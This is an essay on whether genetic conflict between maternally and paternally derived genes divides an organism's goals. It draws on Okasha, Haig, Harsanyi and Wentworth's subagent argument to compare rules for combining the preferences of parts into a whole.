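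Culture can supply aims that differ more fundamentally from evolved ones, as in Haig's example of religious celibacy. Suppose celibate teachers have no children, but each trains an average of 1.2 successors. The ideal of celibacy then spreads by 20 per cent per generation. Like a selfish genetic element, it spreads by a route that most of the genome doesn't share. But celibacy works against almost all the teacher's genes alike, whichever parent they came from, so there is little conflict among the genes themselves.

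The comparison between ideas and genes is loose. People alter ideas as they pass them on, and may adopt an ideal because they find the reasons for it convincing. A teacher may also keep the vow without difficulty. What helps an idea spread can hinder the spread of genes without dividing the person who holds the idea, just as two sets of genes can be opposed without causing inner conflict.

### What would distinguish genetic conflict?

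The explanations make different predictions about when inner conflict should be worst.

| Explanation | What is opposed | When conflict should be worst |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | Preferences at different times | As a smaller reward becomes available |
| Planner and doer | Long-term and short-term goals | When present pleasure has later costs |
| Habit and planning | Methods of choosing, not goals | When a familiar situation changes |
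| Limited computing power | Goals of parts that serve one interest | When a problem exceeds what the brain can compute |
| Mismatch | Evolved tendencies and present welfare | In conditions our ancestors didn't face |
| Culture | Learned aims and evolved ones | When a learned aim reduces reproduction |
| Conflict between maternally and paternally derived genes | Interests of the two sets of genes | When a choice affects kin related more closely through one parent |

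The genetic conflict explanation predicts that maternally and paternally expressed genes will have opposite effects on the same choice. Under the rival explanations, genes may well affect how steeply someone discounts delayed rewards, but it shouldn't matter which parent they came from.

Researchers have looked for such effects in mice, most directly in the experiments on waiting for a larger drink, but those experiments covered only two genes. If a theory predicts the direction of each gene's effect, two predictions would both be right by chance one time in four, but ten would all be right by chance only about one time in a thousand. The large studies of human DNA have also looked for opposite effects and found them for growth and metabolism, which aren't choices.

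The kinship theory also predicts that the effects will appear mainly in dealings with kin who are related through only one parent. Disabling a paternally expressed gene of this kind should make an animal more generous to its maternal half-siblings and less generous to its paternal ones, with little change towards full siblings or strangers. If this result had a 60 per cent chance of appearing were the theory right and a 10 per cent chance were it wrong, finding it would raise the theory's probability from an initial 50 per cent to about 86 per cent. The existence of inner conflict alone could not raise it nearly as much.

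The mouse experiments on *Grb10*, *Nesp55* and *Peg3* didn't include this comparison. The evidence on suckling and night waking in Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes comes closer, but it covers only a baby's demands on its mother, not on its father.

If a person treats maternal and paternal half-siblings differently, familiarity or custom could explain it without imprinted genes. Children more often grow up with their mother's other children than with their father's, and some societies pass land or names down through fathers. To attribute the difference in treatment to an imprinted gene, researchers would need to show that it changes with the gene's activity.

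Finally, conflict over siblings should be stronger in species whose females more often have offspring by several males. Hyperbolic discounting and limited computing power give no reason to expect this difference.

Body size in the deer mouse crosses showed this pattern. Researchers could use the same crosses to look for it in behaviour, by comparing how hard the young compete with their siblings for milk. Comparing human societies with high and low divorce rates would be much less useful, because selection depends on mating patterns over many generations.

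All three predictions concern what an animal or person does, but opposed genes can produce a steady choice. To test for inner conflict, researchers would also have to measure hesitation or changes of mind. If genetic conflict causes hesitation over helping a half-sibling, disabling one of the opposed genes should reduce it, but have little effect on hesitation over equally difficult choices that don't involve kin.

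## Can an agent with conflicting parts be treated as having one set of goals?

Biologists often explain an animal's behaviour by treating the animal as an agent with a goal. They might say that a worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers because she wants the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. The bee needn't want anything for this to be a useful summary of why the behaviour evolved. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argued that such summaries are justified only if the organism has unity of purpose, which it has if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, usually its own fitness or inclusive fitness.

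Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains this requirement by separating functions from goals. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, but we describe the whole meerkat as wanting to warn its companions. Biologists can work out the function of each trait separately, but to attribute a goal to the whole animal, they have to assume that the functions fit together.

Okasha finds a similar requirement in people. A person's goals should be roughly compatible, and their actions should tend to further those goals. Small lapses don't matter, but if there are too many we can no longer say what the person is trying to do.

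Genetic conflict can violate either half of the requirement. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have a form of the X chromosome that stops them producing sperm with a Y. Their mating behaviour helps them reproduce, but the lack of Y sperm benefits only the X chromosome, so the fly resembles a person with two incompatible goals. Parasites can have the same effect. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke forages normally by day but climbs a blade of grass each evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the fluke to complete its life cycle.

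Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Killing them could spread the gene, but it works against the mouse's goal of leaving surviving offspring, so she resembles a person who acts against their own aims.

An organism can therefore be treated as an agent only if its genes have little or no conflict. Okasha thinks most organisms meet this condition because they have evolved ways to suppress such conflict. He takes no position on whether Trivers and Haig were right about the human mind. His claim is about when it makes sense to describe organisms as agents, and it would be true even if genetic conflict had no effect on anyone's choices.

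### How much unity does an agent need?

Birch objects that unity of purpose isn't enough to make something an agent. The parts of a watch all serve one purpose, but nobody explains a watch by treating it as an agent with a goal. He thinks organisms differ from watches because their behaviour is flexible, so they face something like choices. His objection doesn't settle whether an agent also needs unity of purpose, which is the question genetic conflict raises.

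Robert Wilson, reviewing Okasha's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that requiring unity of purpose settles which organisms count as agents. If every trait had to serve a single goal, biased transmission and genomic imprinting would disqualify most organisms. Okasha clearly doesn't intend anything so strict, but Wilson asks what determines how much disunity is too much once some is allowed.

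One example is plants whose mitochondrial genes stop them making pollen. Okasha says we can't treat male sterility as a goal of the plant, so we should treat it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes. Wilson replies that we could describe the plant as tolerating the sterility, or as having decided to put up with it. We say such things about people, whose goals are often somewhat disordered, and still treat them as agents.

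Wilson makes a similar point about red fire ants. Workers with one version of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that lack that version, probably recognising them by smell. Biologists usually explain this as a greenbeard effect, in which the gene benefits from the elimination of its rival. But the whole ant kills the queen, and Wilson sees no need to treat the gene as the agent.

In a later paper, Okasha accepts that unity can be approximate, which answers the objection that requiring unity is too strict. He doesn't say how much disunity is too much, but he argues that a biologist who treated the fruit fly as fully unified would fail to understand its sperm production.

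Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that treating something as an agent is justified if it helps biologists make testable predictions. To call a value of a trait optimal, they have to specify an agent and a goal, but they don't have to believe that the trait has reached that value. Treating the mitochondrial genes as the agent predicts that the gene responsible for sterility will be in the mitochondria and that the genes that restore pollen will be in the nucleus. Saying that the plant tolerates sterility gives no reason to expect either, so Wilson's redescription of the plant is of little use by Gardner's standard.

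Wilson is still right that unity comes in degrees. A person with a few imprinted genes in conflict is still an agent, just as a person with a few incompatible wishes is.

### What makes a set of goals consistent?

Whether an organism has unity of purpose depends on why its traits evolved. Economists and decision theorists use a different standard for whether an agent has one set of goals, based only on how the agent would choose.

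An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it also likes X at least as much as Z. An agent that meets both conditions can rank any finite list of options from best to worst, with ties where it is indifferent.

Choices under risk need two further conditions. Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers an even chance of X or Z to an even chance of Y or Z, and likewise for any other odds. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it considers some gamble between X and Z as good as Y. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet all four conditions acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the gamble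 with the highest average utility. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

None of these conditions is about the agent's parts, so an agent could meet them all, or fail to, whether or not its parts conflict.

Birch discusses a case of the latter kind, devised by the economist Arthur Robson. An animal can choose between two gambles, each with two equally likely results. The first gives it 9 offspring or 1, and the second gives it 8 or 1. An individual trying to have as many offspring as possible would take the first. In Robson's case, though, everyone who takes the first gamble shares a single coin toss, as they might if the result depends on whether the summer is dry, while those who take the second each get their own toss.

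Over one good summer and one bad one, an allele that favours the shared gamble multiplies its carriers by 9 × 1 = 9. An allele that favours the separate gambles multiplies them by about 4.5 each summer, or 20.25 over the two. Selection therefore favours the separate gambles, even though they look worse to the individual.

Okasha used this mechanism to build a model in which animals evolve to violate independence, meaning that they prefer one gamble to another but reverse the preference when the same payoff is added to both. Birch describes such cases as a conflict between an organism and its genes. But the genes inherited from the mother and those inherited from the father needn't have different interests, since both leave more copies if the animal chooses this way. It isn't known whether real animals choose this way for this reason, and Birch calls for experiments.

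### Three parts and four ways to combine them

Now consider an agent with three parts and three options. The numbers show how much each part favours each option.

| Option | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An agent's three parts can each rank three options consistently but differently. Part 1 ranks them A, B, C, part 2 ranks them B, C, A, and part 3 ranks them C, A, B. Whether the whole agent is consistent depends on the rule that combines their rankings.

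| Rule | Result for the whole agent | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal weights | B, then C, then A | Nothing |
| A veto for each part | No ranking of A, B and C | Completeness |
| Majority rule | A over B, B over C, C over A | Transitivity |
| Control passes from part to part | A, then B, then C as the favourite | Stability over time |

**Fixed weights.** With equal weights, the scores add up to 13 for A, 18 for B and 15 for C, so the agent ranks B first. If part 3 counted double, the totals would be 16, 18 and 25, and C would come first. Changing the weights changes the agent's goals, but any fixed set of weights gives each option one total and therefore produces a single ranking. Gambles can be ranked the same way. With equal weights, an even chance of A or B is worth 15.5, slightly more than C.

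In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about individuals and society that applies equally to parts and a whole. It assumes that the preferences of each part and of the whole among gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the whole is indifferent between two gambles whenever every part is. The whole's utility must then be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, plus a constant. If the whole also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one part does and no part has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive. A consistent whole that respects agreement among its parts in this way therefore acts as if it gave each part's utility a fixed weight.

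The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and preferences alone can't determine them. Multiplying all of part 1's scores by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but the totals become 103, 90 and 15, and A comes first.

A related problem affects another of Harsanyi's arguments, which Okasha (2012) applied to genetics in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*. Harsanyi imagined an observer who must choose between societies, with an equal chance of becoming any member of the one chosen. He concluded that this observer would choose the society with the highest average utility. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected, among other things, that calculating the average requires comparing different people's utilities, and the theory of preferences gives no way to compare them.

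Okasha argues that a biological version of the argument avoids their criticism. Under fair meiosis, gene copies are much like the observer, who has an even chance of becoming anyone. Genes also have a natural common unit, the expected number of copies. The same reasoning applies to uninformed genes, which do best when the average result for maternally and paternally derived genes is highest.

Suppose each part can veto a change, so the agent keeps the option it has unless every part prefers the alternative. Part 1 would veto a move from A to B, part 2 would veto a move from B to A, and at least one part would veto any other move between the three options. The agent therefore has no ranking of A, B and C.

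The agent is not indifferent between A and B, because an indifferent agent would switch from A to B if B improved even slightly. Adding a point to B for every part would still leave part 1 with 9 for B and 10 for A, so part 1 would still block the move. The agent does rank some options, though. All three parts would prefer A to A with a fee that took one point from each of them.

Under majority rule, the agent's preferences are circular, because parts 1 and 3 prefer A to B, parts 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and parts 2 and 3 prefer C to A. If the agent starts with A, someone could offer to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, taking one point from every part each time. A majority would gain from each swap even after losing the point, but after three swaps the agent would have A again and every part would be three points worse off.

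If control passes from part to part, the agent wants A while part 1 is in control, B while part 2 is, and C while part 3 is. If it can pay to switch each time, it can lose as much as under majority rule. These reversals alone don't show that the agent has three parts, because hyperbolic discounting also produces reversals in an agent with only one way of valuing rewards.

### Which rule do gene effects resemble?

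Under fixed weights, genetic conflict can change what a person wants most, but they still have one set of goals. Under the other rules, it can leave them without a single ranking.

Most known effects of imprinted genes seem most like fixed weights. The genes change how much of a product a cell makes or how many cells grow in part of the brain. Spurrett argues that opposed changes of this kind can produce one net tendency. A paternally expressed gene that made one motive stronger would be like doubling the weight on part 3. The agent would now reliably prefer C to B.

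The resemblance isn't exact, because adding up the effects of genes is different from adding up their interests. In the earlier example, a baby's maternally derived genes do best if it cries four units a day, and its paternally derived genes do best if it cries six. If conflict has escalated so far that the baby cries seven units every day, both sets of genes would do better at six. No weighted sum of their interests with positive weights could rank seven above six. The baby therefore breaks the condition about respecting agreement among the parts, even though its crying is steady and could still fit one stable ranking.

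A gene's influence on behaviour depends on the strength of its effect, and nothing in the brain counts how many genes favour each option. Majority rule is therefore a poor model of how conflicting genes affect behaviour, even though the phrase "parliament of genes" suggests voting.

If maternally derived, paternally derived and uninformed genes each had one vote as a group, majority voting could not produce a cycle. Each option's result for the uninformed genes is the average of its results for the other two groups. The uninformed genes therefore favour the same option as the maternal and paternal genes when those two agree, and have the deciding vote when they disagree. The majority always follows the uninformed genes, whose ranking is consistent. A cycle would need a group whose interests aren't an average of the others', such as X-linked or mitochondrial genes.

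Genes generally don't have vetoes either. A suppressor can silence a particular selfish element, but that doesn't let it block every change in behaviour that would harm the suppressor. An evolved brain might contain systems that can each stop an action, but the same genes could benefit from all of them.

Genetic conflict could most plausibly make someone inconsistent by causing control to pass from one part of them to another. Bob's habit of giving Maddy a gift in the morning and taking it back in the evening would be an example, but no known imprinted gene has an influence that comes and goes like this.

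### Does an agent with unranked options lose out?

A veto rule leaves gaps in the agent's preferences, and theorists disagree about whether those gaps are a defect. John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019), a post on an online forum about aligning artificial intelligence with human aims, that the gaps needn't be a defect.

Wentworth gives a counterexample to a common reading of what he calls coherence theorems, that any agent either acts as if it maximised a utility function or throws away resources. His agent keeps pepperoni pizza if it has pepperoni and mushroom pizza if it has mushroom. No single utility function over toppings describes this agent, because each topping would need a higher utility than the other. But nobody can trick it into giving anything up, since it refuses to swap in either direction.

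Wentworth describes such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. If one member prefers pepperoni on a pizza and the other prefers mushroom, the committee changes nothing unless both agree. In a follow-up post, *Why Not Subagents?*, he recalls applying the same idea to financial markets, where he argued that a market of traders who each maximise utility can be impossible to exploit even though the market as a whole doesn't maximise utility.

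An agent with unranked options can end up worse off if it is careless. Suppose the agent with three parts has A and trades it for B, because it has no preference between them. It then trades B for a version of A that every part scores one point lower, because it doesn't rank those two either. The agent now has something that every part likes less than A. Wentworth's committee avoids this because part 1 blocks the trade of A for B. An agent with no committee can also avoid it by remembering what it has given up and never accepting anything worse.

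Critics reply that an agent with vetoes may avoid losses but still miss certain gains. In Haig's example, helping either of Bob's two half-siblings was worth +2 to one set of his genes and −1 to the other, so helping both was worth +1 to each set. If Bob had two inner parts, each favouring one set of genes and able to veto any gift, each would block the gift that harmed its set, and both sets would end up with 0 instead of +1.

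This problem disappears if Bob knows that he will have both opportunities. He can then compare whole plans, even without a complete ranking of them, and both parts prefer helping both half-siblings to helping neither.

The problem is harder to solve if Bob will have only one of the two opportunities and doesn't know which. If they are equally likely, a policy of helping whichever half-sibling needs it has an expected value of +0.5 for each part. But when the time comes, one part always stands to lose 1 and would block the gift. The parts would therefore have to give up their vetoes beforehand to benefit from the policy. Bob would then choose whether to help as if he were adding the two parts' scores with equal weights. So parts that can make binding agreements may have a reason to replace vetoes with fixed weights. Bob's genes could do so only if selection produced a mechanism with the same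 effect.

Another criticism is that unranked options don't show that an agent has subagents. Someone may be unable to rank two jobs because they know too little about them or haven't had time to compare them. We could still describe this person as a committee whose members agree wherever the person has a preference and disagree wherever the person has none. Some of Wentworth's readers take his claim this way, as a description of behaviour rather than of what is inside the agent. This reading seems more defensible, but it doesn't support Trivers's claim that we literally have two selves.

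The same problem arises for an agent that ranks every option. Someone who saw the agent in the example always choose B over C and C over A could not tell whether it had three equally weighted parts or a single part with that ranking, so its consistency would not show that its parts were united. We also can't predict whether an agent will choose consistently just from knowing that selection favoured different outcomes for different genes, because that depends on how the genes' effects combine.
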